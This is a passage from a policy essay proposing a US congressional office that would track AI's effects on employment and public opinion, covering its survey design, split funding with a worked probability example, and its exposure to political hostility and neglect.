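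The office would do little research of its own. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau would supply figures on hiring, hours and pay. A university group would study public opinion under a five-year contract, as in Germany. The group would interview the same 10,000 people every year about where they get their answers, test how well they manage without AI, and measure how far conversations with AI models change their views. It would report only the size and direction of any change, and would not send companies anyone's posts.

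Most questions would stay the same each year, and each party's leaders could add two of their own. The Rathenau Instituut's repeated survey of trust in science shows why repeating questions is useful. Its 2025 edition found that trust had risen overall but that the group with low trust had also grown. A single poll could not have shown this, and neither side of a debate can easily use it as a slogan. The law would fix the publication date and require the office to release the report to everyone at once, with a page of figures for every state and, where the samples allowed, every congressional district. POST has tried something similar by matching a report on biogas plants to the constituencies where the plants were.

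The money could come from two spending bills, one for Congress and one for the Labor Department. As an invented example, suppose each bill had an independent 10 per cent chance of dropping its share in a given year:

- with one source, the chance of losing everything is 10 per cent;
- with two, the chance of losing everything is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent;
- with two, the chance of losing exactly one share is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent.

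Splitting the money makes losing all of it less likely but partial cuts more likely. If the same party leaders controlled both bills, the cuts would tend to happen together, and the risk of losing everything would rise back towards 10 per cent. It would be safer for Congress to provide all five years of the contract's money at the start, in October 2027, because opponents in 2029 would then have to pass a law to take it back.

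A hostile president would find it hard to interfere with the director or the contract, but could still damage the half of the report about work by dismissing the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as President Trump did in 2025, or by cutting the staff who run its surveys. The office could buy payroll data from private firms as a check, though these data cover some kinds of employer better than others. AI companies could also stop sharing their usage records, because this design doesn't require them to share.

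The half about opinion would be more exposed to pressure from Congress. If the 2030 report found that a popular chatbot moved users towards one party, the other party's committee chairs could subpoena the university researchers, as happened at Stanford. The law could fund their legal defence, but colleagues might still decide that the subject was too much trouble. The two halves should therefore have separate contracts, so that the figures on jobs could continue if the survey stopped.

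Indifference would be harder to guard against than hostility. Members might stop sending in questions after a few years, and could then take the office's $10 million or so to pay for something every party liked, as happened to the Danish board's grant in 2011. A director would have some warning, since the number of questions would fall first.
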